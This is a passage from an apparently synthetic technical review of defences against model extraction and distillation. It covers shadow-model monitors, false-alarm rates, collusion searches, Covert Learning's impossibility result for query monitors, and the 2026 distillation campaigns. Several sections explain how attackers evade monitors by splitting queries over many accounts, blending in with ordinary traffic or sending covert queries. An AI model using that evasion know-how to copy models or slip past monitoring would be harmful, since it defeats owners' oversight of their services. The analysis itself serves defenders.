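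| Client | Shadow-model score | Suspicion from query patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, many typical inputs | High | Low |
| Honest, narrow or unusual inputs | Usually low | High |
| Attacker with data like the target's | High | Low |
| Attacker with artificial or unrelated data | Depends on how well the shadow learns from it | High |

An owner could use both methods and raise an alarm only when both scores are high. This would clear both kinds of honest client in the table and still catch an attacker who sends general photographs and gets a good copy from them. It would miss an attacker with data like the target's, who looks the same as an honest heavy user on both measures. None of these studies tested the combination.

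The two methods may also complement each other against an attacker who hides among ordinary queries. Pal and colleagues simulated attackers who mixed attack queries with honest-looking ones. On the clothing classifier, VarDetect caught attackers at a threshold of 0.25 when 15% of their queries were attack queries, but missed them at 5%. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, attackers using other photographs could often evade HODA when 90% of the images they sent were ordinary. But ordinary images are good training material, so each new one would tend to raise the shadow's score while making the client look more normal. The attacker could avoid this by repeating the same few ordinary images, which would do little to improve the shadow.

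Cheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, reject the assumption that attackers' queries look different, calling it "increasingly unreliable". Companies now train large models on huge, varied collections of public data, and attackers can gather similarly broad data, so it is hard to say what would count as unusual. This criticism is an argument for their own defence, not a measurement of how often detectors fail. But it fits the results of Atli and colleagues, whose detector did worst when the target's classes overlapped most with the attacker's photographs.

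Cheng and colleagues therefore protect the model without trying to identify attackers. They replace it with a group of models trained to answer ordinary inputs accurately and to be hard to copy. Every client gets the same treatment, so no one is falsely accused, but the owner doesn't learn who might be copying the model.

### How many alarms would be right

Suppose a share *a* of clients are attackers, the detection rate is *D* and the false-positive rate is *F*. The share of alarms that are right is

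*aD* / (*aD* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

The first row of the table is the example from the start, with 10,000 clients and ten attackers. The other rows use the rates measured for HODA and ADD. The table treats them all as rates per client, which makes ADD look better than it is, because an honest client sends many windows of queries and each one could set off a false alarm.

| Rates | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
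|---|---|---|---|
| Example: 90% and 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| HODA, test images: 100% and 0.02% | 10 | 2 | 83% |
| ADD, photographs from another source: 95% and 1.07% | 9.5 | 107 | 8% |
| ADD, postal digits: 95% and 8.04% | 9.5 | 803 | 1% |
| ADD, three postal digits: 95% and 14.47% | 9.5 | 1,446 | 0.7% |

The choice of honest clients in the test could thus decide whether most alarms are right or almost none are. We have no false-positive rate for a shadow-model score to put into the formula. Yao and colleagues found high average scores for honest clients, which suggests that the rate could be large, but an average doesn't show how many clients would cross a given threshold.

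By the same formula, with ten attackers among 10,000 clients and a detection rate of 90%, the false-positive rate must be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. Repeated checks make this harder to achieve. A monitor that checked each client once a month, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, would flag about 11% of honest clients within a year. A shadow's successive scores come from overlapping logs, so they aren't independent, and its false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same heavy users.

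An owner who treats the score as a measure of exposure can tolerate more alarms, since an alarm is then not an accusation. But someone still has to decide what to do about each one, and it may be practical to review 100 alarms to find nine attackers but not to review 1,446.

### A test that would settle it

A convincing test would compare honest clients and attackers who have sent the same number of queries. Scores tend to rise with the size of the log, so a monitor tested on heavy attackers and light customers could tell them apart by volume alone. For the same reason, the researchers should include a simple query count as a baseline. If the shadow-model score did no better than the count on clients with mixed volumes, training the shadow models would be hard to justify.

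The honest clients should come from real logs if a provider will share them. Otherwise, the simulated clients should include customers who are hard for existing detectors to classify correctly, such as those who use only a few classes, have data from another source, or send runs of nearly identical images. They should also include heavy users with typical data, who are the hardest for a shadow model to classify correctly. No honest client's queries should appear in the reference set, an overlap that may have occurred in the test by Yao and colleagues.

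If a monitor raises no false alarms among *n* independent honest clients, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.09% therefore takes more than 3,300 clients with no false alarms. PRADA's 30 simulated clients could only have shown that it was below about 10%. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 clients for CIFAR-10, but they drew them all from the same 6,000 images, so these don't count as 10,000 independent clients.

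The researchers should fix the threshold, the list of learners and the training settings on one group of clients and then test them on another. The monitor shouldn't receive the target's architecture, since the test is meant to measure how well the monitor works without that information. The test should include attacks that are new to the monitor, with at least one that uses data like the target's and one that uses artificial queries, because the shadow is likely to fail on them in different ways.

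The results should include the full curve of detection rate against false-positive rate, with enough detail at low false-positive rates. The area under this curve, a common summary, is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. ADD's area was 0.98 with the postal digits, but its false-positive rate at 95% detection was still 8.0%. For a service with few attackers, the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be much more useful.

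The researchers should also report the curve separately for each kind of attacker. For an attacker whose data matches an honest client's in kind and quantity, the score should do no better than guessing, and a good result would suggest a flaw in the test. It is unclear how well the score would identify other attackers. An attacker who picks unusually informative queries might produce a better shadow than an honest client with a log of the same size, and the score could then be evidence of intent as well as exposure. If honest clients usually produce the better shadows, as the CIFAR-10 figures suggest, a high score would be evidence against the client being such an attacker.

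## Attacks spread over many accounts, and the cost of watching them

A monitor that scores each client separately works only if an attacker uses one account. An attacker with many accounts can divide the queries among them and train the substitute on all the answers, while each of the monitor's shadow models learns from only one account's share. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*.

An attacker can copy a logistic regression with 20 features using 21 queries. If each query comes from a different account, the monitor trains 21 shadow models on one query-answer pair each, and each shadow can only repeat the one answer in its log. All 21 shadows score as low as a constant guess, even though the attacker has an exact copy.

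Detectors that judge each account by its queries have the same weakness. Khilar simulated copying campaigns in the logs of a public chatbot, spreading about 1,640 queries a week over 50 accounts so that each sent no more than a typical user. The per-account tests caught at most 1% of the campaigns. *FlowGuard* (2026) describes a detector that judges each query separately, so dividing the queries among accounts doesn't help the attacker. But one query reveals little about how much of the model a client could rebuild.

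The 2017 monitor by Kesarwani and colleagues can score groups of clients as well as individual ones. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) overlooks this when it states that no extraction detector had yet combined data across users.

### The clients who together know most

Kesarwani and colleagues look for the *k* clients, out of *n*, who could build the best copy by sharing their answers. The brute-force method tries every possible group. It merges the logs of the *k* clients, grows a decision tree from them, and computes the tree's information gain on the reference set. The result is the group with the highest gain and its extraction status. The number of trees is

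*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

which is 252 for 10 clients and *k* = 5. For 24,000 clients it is about 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, far too many to train.

The greedy method adds one client at a time. It starts with the client whose own tree has the highest gain, tries every other client as a partner, keeps the best pair, then looks for the best third member, and so on. The number of trees is

*n* + (*n* − 1) + … + (*n* − *k* + 1) = *kn* − *k*(*k* − 1)/2

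With *k* = 5, this is 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 6 = 40 for 10 clients and 119,990 for 24,000.

Neither method requires the learner to be a tree, so if the target's algorithm is unknown, the monitor could try every learner on its list and keep the best score for each group. But the owner has to choose *k* without knowing how many accounts an attacker has. If *k* = 5 and an attacker divides the queries evenly among 100 accounts, the group can contain at most 5% of the attack's queries. With *k* = 100, the greedy search needs about 2.4 million shadow models, and real campaigns have used thousands of accounts.

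### What the greedy search can miss

Suppose a target answers "no" to the whole numbers from 1 to 50 and "yes" to those from 51 to 100, and the reference set contains all 100 numbers. An attacker sends 1 to 50 from account A and 51 to 100 from account B. An honest client, C, sends only 30 and 90. A tree trained on a log places its dividing line halfway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" in that log.

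| Logs used | Dividing line | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, since every answer is "no" | 0 bits |
| B | None, since every answer is "yes" | 0 bits |
| C | 60 | 0.61 bits |
| C and A | 70 | 0.40 bits |
| C and B | 40.5 | 0.61 bits |
| A and B | 50.5 | 1 bit |

For *k* = 2, the greedy search starts with C, adds B, and reports an extraction status of 61%. Brute force would find A and B, which together have a status of 100%. With a threshold of 80%, the owner would get no warning from the greedy search. With a threshold of 60%, the owner would get a warning about C, an honest client, and B, one of the attacker's two accounts. For *k* = 3, the search would add A and reach 100%, but the attacker could then use more accounts.

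Kesarwani and colleagues prove no guarantee for the greedy search. A classical result does guarantee that a greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, of the best possible score under two conditions. Adding a client must never lower the score, and a client must never add more to a larger group than to a smaller one within it. *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications* (2017) relaxes the condition of diminishing returns and gives the guarantee

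(1/*α*)(1 − *e*<sup>−*αγ*</sup>)

where *γ* is 1 if returns always diminish and lower the further they are from doing so, and *α* is a measure of the score's curvature. As *γ* falls to 0, so does the guarantee.

The example breaks both conditions, because account A adds nothing by itself but a full bit when combined with B, and it lowers the gain when combined with C. Even if the 63% guarantee held, it would be weak protection, since a group that had extracted the whole model could appear in the results as having extracted only 63% of it.

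### Ranges in place of shadows

Kesarwani and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation and trains no shadow models. It uses the coverage measure described earlier. For each leaf that a client's queries have reached, the monitor stores only the range of each feature among those queries. Any input that lies between two queries in the same leaf also reaches that leaf, so the client knows the answer everywhere in the box that the queries span.

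The volume a client has covered in leaf *l* is the product of the ranges over all features *j*:

*V*<sub>l</sub> = Π<sub>j</sub> (max<sub>lj</sub> − min<sub>lj</sub>)

For each class *i*, the monitor adds up these volumes over the leaves that give that answer and divides by the total volume of the class in the target, which gives a covered share *E*<sub>i</sub>. If *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the training data in class *i*, then

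status = 100 × Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>*E*<sub>i</sub>

Suppose 30% of the training data is "refuse" and 70% is "grant". A client who has covered half of the "refuse" volume and a fifth of the "grant" volume has a status of 100 × (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 29%.

The monitor can discard each query after updating the ranges. A tree with seven leaves and two features needs 28 numbers per client. To score a group, the monitor combines its members' ranges, which takes a little arithmetic instead of training a new tree. The greedy search still examines as many groups as before, and it can still miss accounts that cover little of the tree individually but much more as a group. For example, if two accounts each send one query, in opposite corners of a leaf, neither covers any of the leaf alone, but their combined ranges cover all of it.

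Kesarwani and colleagues tested this method on ten clients all running the path-finding attack at the same time. On one of the models, after 1,000 queries from each client, the status was 28% for one client, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five. A threshold of 50% would therefore have caught the group of three but no single client. The status rose similarly when the ten clients sent random queries and the monitor used information gain.

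If each client had covered an independent 28% of the model, three would have covered 63% and five 81%. The lower actual figures suggest that the clients covered many of the same parts of the model, which makes sense because each attacked the whole tree in the same way. Accounts that divided the leaves among themselves could probably have covered more with the same number of queries. All ten clients were attackers, so the test shows that the status rises as logs are combined, but it doesn't show whether the search can pick out colluders among many honest clients.

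This method works only for decision trees that report the leaf for each query, so it doesn't cover the setting where the algorithm is unknown. The owner also has to supply the volume and share of each class, and the method ignores categorical features such as employment status.

IBM's patent on colluding users, described earlier, seems to cover this approach rather than the search that trains a tree for each group. Kesarwani and colleagues filed it in May 2018, and IBM received the grant on 5 March 2024. The inventors are three of the four people who wrote the 2017 paper.

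### Honest clients in the pool

Combining clients' logs makes false alarms more likely. If each honest client has covered an independent tenth of a model, five of them together have covered 41% of it and twenty have covered 88%. Real customers' queries overlap more than this, which lowers the figures, but searching for the clients who complement each other best raises them. On a busy service, some group of honest clients will probably always have a high status.

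The last section suggested treating a high score as a measure of exposure, whether or not the client is honest. That works less well for groups, because one large customer may someday misuse its own answers, but five unrelated customers are unlikely ever to combine theirs.

The threshold must therefore be higher for a group than for a single client, and it must rise with *k*. An owner could run the search on past periods that seem free of attacks and set the threshold above the highest status found. Khilar calibrated detectors that compare groups of accounts by their queries in this way, and concluded that such a detector catches attackers only when they stand out more than every honest group active that week. Honest groups can be very distinctive. When 3 or 10 simulated accounts ran a standard set of mathematics questions through the model, as a team evaluating it might, they set off the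 alarm in 79–80% of weeks, about as often as copying campaigns did.

Khilar also proves that if an honest group that behaves exactly like the attackers appears in a share *π* of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of *α* can catch the attackers in at most a share *α*/*π* of weeks. For example, if the false-alarm rate is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of ten, the test can catch the attackers in at most 10% of weeks. The same limit should apply to a shadow-model score, because the target's answers depend only on the queries and so can't separate two groups that send the same ones.

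### Training time and memory

The table compares the methods for 24,000 clients with 1,000 queries each and *k* = 5, assuming one learner, one set of settings and one round of checks.

| Method | Models trained | Query-answer pairs in the training logs |
|---|---|---|
| One shadow per client | 24,000 | 24 million |
| Greedy search | 119,990 | 360 million |
| Brute force | 6.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
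| Greedy search on ranges | None | None |

The greedy search trains five times as many models as a monitor with one shadow per client, but it processes 15 times as many pairs because later rounds use the merged logs of several clients. The number of pairs processed grows roughly in proportion to the number of clients, the number of queries each one sends, and the square of *k*. For a neural network, the computation per pair also grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

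If each shadow takes one second to train, as a small tree might, the greedy search takes 33 hours on one machine. If each takes one minute, the search takes 83 days. The monitor can train the shadows within a round in parallel, but it must repeat all the training runs for each additional learner or combination of settings.

Memory can also be a problem. Yao and colleagues criticise the monitor for keeping a separate model for every client. A network with 20 million weights takes up about 80 MB, so 24,000 such networks would need 1.9 TB. The query-pattern detector of Mei and colleagues stores 64 KB per account, so a gigabyte holds about 16,000 accounts. It delays each answer by less than 5 milliseconds. A monitor could save memory by keeping only the logs and training each shadow model when it is needed, but the training would take just as long.

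Kesarwani and colleagues added neural networks in their 2018 version, and its abstract describes both of their measures as having low computational overhead. This is plausible for small trees and stored ranges, but much harder to believe for a search that trains 120,000 neural networks.

Combining logs may also weaken privacy. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* warns that an extraction detector with a shared query log could let one user learn about another's queries. For example, if the shadow model is trained on pooled queries, a client might infer something about other clients from when its own account triggers a warning.

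### Linking accounts first

The search takes much less computation if the owner already suspects that certain accounts belong together. The monitor can then merge their logs and train one shadow for the group. *DAWN* (2019), which proposes a way to mark stolen models, suggests linking fake accounts by their IP addresses and query patterns, and requiring a verified phone number or credit card to open an account.

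The timing of requests can also link accounts. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied programs that wait for an answer on one account before sending the next request from another. Given a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked the rest well above unrelated accounts within 20 minutes for several kinds of program (an area under the curve of 0.92–1.00). An attacker can avoid being linked this way by tying each copy of the program to one account. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts produces the same pattern as a campaign, so a high shadow-model score for a linked group does not prove theft.

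Yao and colleagues compare clients in pairs, testing whether their queries lie at similar distances from typical training images. On a simulated service with 100 clients, of whom 2 to 20 were colluding, they report accuracy above 91%. But each client sent 50,000 queries, so the experiment doesn't cover an attack spread thinly over many accounts. The method also treats two clients as colluding unless it finds a difference between their queries, so it would probably link honest clients who send few queries. It had trouble separating two attacks that drew on the same collection of photographs, and might also link honest clients whose data are similar.

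A defence can also make extra accounts less useful without identifying them. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) does this for services that generate text or images, where answers depend partly on random choices, by coordinating those choices across accounts. Each account gets answers of the usual quality, but accounts that send similar queries get statistically related answers, so an attacker learns less from each additional account. This wouldn't protect a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same input, because it has no random choices to coordinate.

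## Queries from which the defender's copy learns nothing

So far, low scores have mainly come from a monitor using an unsuitable learner or an attacker splitting the queries over many accounts. In principle, an owner can fix both by trying more learners and merging the right logs. Even then, a low score doesn't prove that the client has learned little, because the client may know something that isn't in the log.

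Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, call this *side information*. It could be the target's architecture, a known property of its answers, or data from another source. A toy example adapted from Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Quantum Learning*, gives an idea of how much it can matter. Suppose a target takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, counts the "yes" values in a hidden subset of them, and answers whether the count is odd. There are 2<sup>20</sup> possible subsets, and each independent query halves the number that fit the answers. After 15 such queries, 32 are left. A client with noisy records of its own can check these 32 against rough averages from the records and find the right one. The monitor has only the log and must guess. Any two subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs, so the shadow's expected fidelity is

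1/32 × 1 + 31/32 × 1/2 = 52%

while the client's copy is exact. Using cryptography, a client can get a similar advantage without any data of its own.

### Completeness and soundness

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) studies defences that watch a client's queries and try to detect extraction. Such a defence is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches attackers and stops them from copying the model. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a monitor that never warns anyone is complete and one that blocks every account is sound.

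Completeness is like a low false-positive rate, and soundness is like a high detection rate, but a proof of soundness must cover every feasible attack, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Karchmer first gives a simple argument, based on *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *learning*, for when such a proof is possible. A class of models is PAC-learnable if an efficient algorithm, given randomly drawn inputs with their answers, will very probably produce a nearly accurate copy. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

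Suppose a defence lets through only queries that are no more useful than random draws from ordinary inputs. Honest clients pass because they send ordinary inputs, and an attacker who passes has only random examples to learn from. If no efficient algorithm can learn the target from random examples, the attacker can't copy it. The assumption that no such algorithm exists must hold for typical models of the kind being sold, not just the hardest ones.

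Restricting the queries matters because chosen inputs can be far more useful than random ones. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a target model whose answer changes from "no" to "yes" at one point on a line. Finding that point to within a thousandth of the range takes on the order of 1,000 random queries, but only ten if each query halves the remaining interval.

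In this example the monitor learns as much as the client, because anyone who reads the log can see the last interval. Canetti and Karchmer write in *Covert Learning* (2021) that with every earlier algorithm they knew of that learns by choosing its queries, an observer who saw the queries and answers could learn the function too.

### Covert Learning

Canetti and Karchmer looked for a way to learn from queries while an observer who sees them all learns almost nothing. One of their examples is a drug company that pays an outside laboratory to test compounds and doesn't want the laboratory to sell the findings to a competitor.

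*Covert Learning* works on the same principle as encryption. The querying party uses a secret to choose the queries, so that the answers are useful only to someone who has the secret. The observer sees the whole exchange but can't make use of it.

Canetti and Karchmer define the guarantee by comparing the client's real log with one that a simulator produces from random examples of the target's behaviour. No efficient test can tell the two logs apart with more than a negligible advantage. For decision trees, the simulated log is a set of random inputs with the target's answers. An observer can therefore learn no more from the client's log than from random examples.

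The method works for decision trees of *polynomial size*, meaning the number of leaves grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of features. Canetti and Karchmer note that no efficient algorithm was known for learning all such trees from random examples, and finding one would be a major breakthrough.

The difficulty is one of computation, because random examples do contain enough information. With *n* yes-or-no features and *s* leaves, there are fewer than (8*n*)<sup>*s*</sup> different trees. By a textbook result, any such tree that fits

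(*s* ln(8*n*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

random examples has an error rate of at most *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. For 100 features, 50 leaves, and *ε* and *δ* both 1%, this comes to about 34,000 examples. A monitor with unlimited computing time could try all 10<sup>145</sup> or so trees and keep one that fits. A real monitor needs a shortcut, and no known shortcut stays efficient as the trees grow.

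### The impossibility theorem

Karchmer used Covert Learning to prove a limit on monitoring. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence of the kind described above can be sound and also meet a basic form of completeness if a polynomial-size decision tree can compute the target.

A defence that lets honest clients send random inputs must also let through any query log that it can't distinguish from theirs. A covert attacker's log is indistinguishable in this way, yet it gives the attacker a good copy. The argument for provable security required queries to actually be no more useful than random ones, but an efficient defence can check only that they look random. The attacker doesn't need to know how the defence works or adapt to it.

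The assumption is about *Learning Parity with Noise* (LPN), a puzzle like the earlier example with a hidden subset of inputs, except that a fixed share of the answers are wrong. If every answer were correct, ordinary algebra would find the subset from about as many queries as there are inputs, *n*, but with errors all known methods become extremely slow as *n* grows. The theorem requires the *subexponential* version of the assumption, which for the decision-tree method means that solving the puzzle takes more than roughly 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps.

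*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) still describes LPN as a foundational assumption in cryptography. The fastest general method it lists takes about 2<sup>*n*/log *n*</sup> steps and requires an enormous number of examples. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constants, that is about 2<sup>750</sup> steps, compared with the 2<sup>100</sup> the theorem requires.

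The evidence that LPN is hard is weaker than for the related problem Learning With Errors, whose difficulty cryptographers have linked to that of well-studied lattice problems. Aggarwal and colleagues explain that earlier results of this type for LPN fall short of the subexponential strength required here, and their new result is for a version with fewer errors. The attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 affects only lattice-based encryption, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), so it doesn't undermine LPN. If someone found a fast way to solve LPN, the theorem would lose its support, but that alone wouldn't make any monitor sound.

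### Does the theorem cover a shadow-model score?

Karchmer's abstract describes the defences as analysing the distribution of a client's queries. A shadow model also learns from the answers, so it's unclear whether that description covers it.

However, Canetti and Karchmer prove a guarantee that covers queries and answers together. It holds even if the observer chose the target and so, like an owner, knows exactly how it behaves. They point out that Covert Learning can evade extraction monitors, such as the one by Kesarwani and colleagues.

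One can therefore extend the result to shadow models, though this step is an inference. The monitor's whole procedure, from training the shadows to checking the score against a threshold, is one efficient test applied to a log. Let *D* be the share of covert attackers that it flags, and *F* the share of honest clients flagged when they send the same number of random inputs. If *D* and *F* differed noticeably, the monitor would be distinguishing two kinds of log that no efficient test can distinguish. So

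*D* ≈ *F*

whatever the threshold. A monitor that wrongly flags 0.1% of these honest clients will catch about 0.1% of covert attackers.

Adding learners to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the client's learning algorithm takes the secret as an extra input, and the monitor can't supply it.

How low the score falls depends on the target. If the target is easy to learn from random examples, a shadow trained on a covert attacker's log will also be accurate and get a high score. The score then still measures exposure, but honest clients who send random inputs will also get high scores, so the monitor can't single out the attacker. If the target is hard to learn from random examples, both kinds of client get low scores, so the score fails to measure exposure and the attacker passes as harmless.

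Canetti and Karchmer describe a type of target that seems too hard for a shadow to learn from random examples. Its output depends on two small hidden groups of features. The model computes whether the number of "yes" values in one group is odd and whether most values in the other are "yes", then combines the two results. With 1,000 features and about ten in each group, a shadow trained on random examples would probably do little better than guessing. A model that predicts whether a customer will repay a loan is unlikely to work this way.

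### How much this matters in practice

The theorem shows that some attack can get past any such monitor, not that ordinary attacks do. It also concerns what happens as models grow, so it has little bearing on small ones. A tree with 14 yes-or-no features has only 16,384 possible inputs, and a long enough log of random queries will cover most of them. The shadow model would then learn the tree without the client's secret.

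The method for decision trees also uses inputs that look like random strings of bits. Honest clients of an image service don't send random pixels, so the owner could block such queries without affecting those clients. Blocking them would be harder for a service that takes a few dozen yes-or-no features, because random combinations may look plausible. Karchmer extends Covert Learning to some other input distributions, but only if the features vary independently of each other and the target depends on very few of them. In real data, features are usually related, as income is to employment.

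The guarantee for the attacker's copy also applies to random inputs. If the target is itself a small tree, the copy can be almost exact on them. If the best small tree disagrees with the target on 2% of inputs, the guarantee limits the copy's disagreement to about 8%. A model can match its target on random inputs but do noticeably worse on real ones, as the copied spam filter did.

Apparently no one has reported using such an attack against a commercial service. Anand and colleagues, including Karchmer, wrote in 2025 that the original Covert Learning model hadn't led to many new algorithms, perhaps because its requirements are so strict. Their own methods avoid assumptions like LPN but are mainly for learning from quantum data, and several give the learner a second, private source of information.

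*Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on the detection rate of a different kind of defence, which flags queries too similar to recent ones. Such defences are designed to detect attempts to make a model answer wrongly, not extraction.

Wang and colleagues analyse defences that alter the answers, which a theorem about monitoring clients' queries doesn't rule out. They find that adding independent noise to each answer gives little protection, and that the alterations need to depend on the queries. They judge a defence by its performance against the best attack in a given collection, so the result holds only for that collection. Canetti and Karchmer also developed a version of Covert Learning in which the client can detect altered answers. A client who detected them and gave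 up would still have no copy, so the defence would have worked.

### What a low score can prove

The score is a lower bound, so a low score shows only that the learners on the monitor's list learned little from the queries. To conclude that the client has also learned little, the owner must assume that the client has no useful side information and no better learning algorithm.

Counting the possible answers can sometimes prove more. If a service returns one of *K* labels, a client who sends *N* queries can receive at most *K*<sup>*N*</sup> different sequences of answers. Suppose that *M* different targets seemed equally likely to the client beforehand. Its chance of ending up with an exact copy is then at most

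*K*<sup>*N*</sup> / *M*

even with unlimited computing power and any secret it likes, as long as the secret contains no information about the target. In the example with 20 inputs, 15 yes-or-no answers give a client without its own data at most a 2<sup>15</sup>/2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 32, chance.

However, the owner doesn't know *M*, because it depends on what the client knew beforehand, and a client may be satisfied with an approximate copy. The limit is also much weaker if the service returns probabilities. A probability given to six decimal places has about a million possible values, so one answer can carry as much information as 20 yes-or-no answers. For tree-based models, *From Counterfactuals to Trees* gives theoretical bounds on the number of queries needed for extraction, which an owner could compare with a client's query count without training a shadow.

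## Language models and distillation

A classifier returns a label or a few probabilities, but a language model can return pages of text. Counting the possible answers therefore gives only a very loose upper limit on what a client could learn. The text is also well suited to *distillation*, which means training a student model on the output of a stronger teacher model. When an outsider uses distillation to copy a private model, the teacher is the target model and the student is the substitute.

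The attacker usually starts with a capable language model of its own and trains it to give the target's responses a higher probability. Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For a response of *n* tokens, training lowers the loss

ℓ = −(1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*(token *i* | prompt and earlier tokens)

which is small when the student would have predicted the teacher's text.

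Most distillers probably want accuracy more than fidelity. They also want the *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that leads to an answer. *Adversarial Distillation*, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes attackers who ask the target model for this reasoning, submit reasoning for it to correct, or have it grade answers and explain the grades. Honest customers do all of these things too, which makes detection hard.

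### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese companies against Claude, Anthropic's language model. Together, the companies had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main aims |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries |
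| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding over many steps, tool use |

The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic identified the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, with some help from other firms. Its detection tools include classifiers for suspicious prompts and for coordinated accounts, but Anthropic doesn't mention any tool that trains a student model on the traffic.

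The company reported these figures itself, and it also uses them to argue for controls on chip exports. Other companies reported similar attacks that month. According to Lawfare, Google described one that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in a joint advisory (2026) on the large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese AI companies. A notice from WaterISAC (2026), a security network for water utilities, lists the advisory with the number AA26-251A and the date 8 September. The agencies name Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies above. They say the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

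The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025.

The agencies recommend looking for suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, altering responses to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs, such as use around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum usage, and coordinated behaviour across accounts. These signs describe how a client uses the service but don't measure how much the client could have learned.

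Interconnects' *The distillation panic* objects that distillation is an industry standard, and that illicit cases often involve more explicit wrongdoing, such as hacking or faking an identity. A shadow model can't detect a false identity. Stricter identity checks could, but they also inconvenience honest customers. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) describes a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping access easy.

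### How a shadow check would work on text

For text, the monitor would start with a small model whose weights anyone can download. It would fine-tune a copy on one client's prompts and the target's responses, then measure how far the copy had moved toward the target. No published traffic detector appears to work this way. Khilar used the student models described earlier to measure an attacker's gain, but not to trigger the alarm.

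Two studies show how much training a student model can involve. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 responses by adjusting a small set of added weights. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on about 1,000 responses each, using two high-end graphics processors per run. Training one student for each of 24,000 accounts would be very expensive, so the monitor would first have to link accounts or pick out the most suspicious ones.

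The monitor also needs a definition of "similar". For questions with short answers, such as multiple-choice or arithmetic problems, it can count matching answers and compute fidelity as before. This doesn't work for an essay or a long program, because two good responses rarely match word for word. If the service picks tokens partly at random, the target's own responses to the same prompt will differ from one run to the next.

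Token probabilities avoid this problem. The monitor collects the target's responses to a reference set of prompts, and computes the average loss ℓ that the open model gives those responses before and after training:

movement = ℓ<sub>before</sub> − ℓ<sub>after</sub>

A movement of 0.1 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the shadow gives to the target's tokens has risen by about 11%. The method needs the probability of each token from the shadow, but only text from the target.

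A third option is to measure ability, which is closer to what most distillers want. If *S* is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, then the share of the gap that the shadow has closed is

(*S*<sub>after</sub> − *S*<sub>before</sub>) / (*S*<sub>target</sub> − *S*<sub>before</sub>)

Benchmark scores are noisy, and training a student on a short log may not raise them. Of the 24 students that Rawat and colleagues trained with ordinary prompts, five failed to improve on both of two mathematics benchmarks. A monitor that checked only for such gains could have missed the logs used to train those five.

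### Subtracting prior likeness

Language models resemble each other before any distillation, because they learn from much of the same public text and some have already learned from each other's output. Rawat and colleagues tried to work out which of four candidates had taught each of 19 students, and their results show how badly this resemblance can mislead a measure of similarity. The table gives the share of students for which three measures picked the right teacher, where guessing would give 25%.

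| Measure | Taught by Llama 3.3 70B | Taught by Qwen3 8B | Taught by GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of short word sequences | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Probability the student gives the teacher's text | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, relative to the model before distillation | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Raw probability failed because some teachers produce text that is easy for any model to predict. Comparing the student's probabilities with those of the same model before distillation corrects for this. A monitor can easily make this comparison because it has the exact model from which it trained the shadow.

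Even so, not all movement toward the target is specific to it. A thousand worked solutions in mathematics would bring a small model closer to any model that writes worked solutions. The monitor could measure this effect by training a second copy, the *control*, on another open model's responses to the same prompts. Suppose the loss on the target's reference responses is 1.10 before training, and after training it is 0.90 for the control and 0.80 for the shadow. The shadow's loss has fallen by 0.30, but training on the open model's responses gave a drop of 0.20, so only 0.10 is specific to the target.

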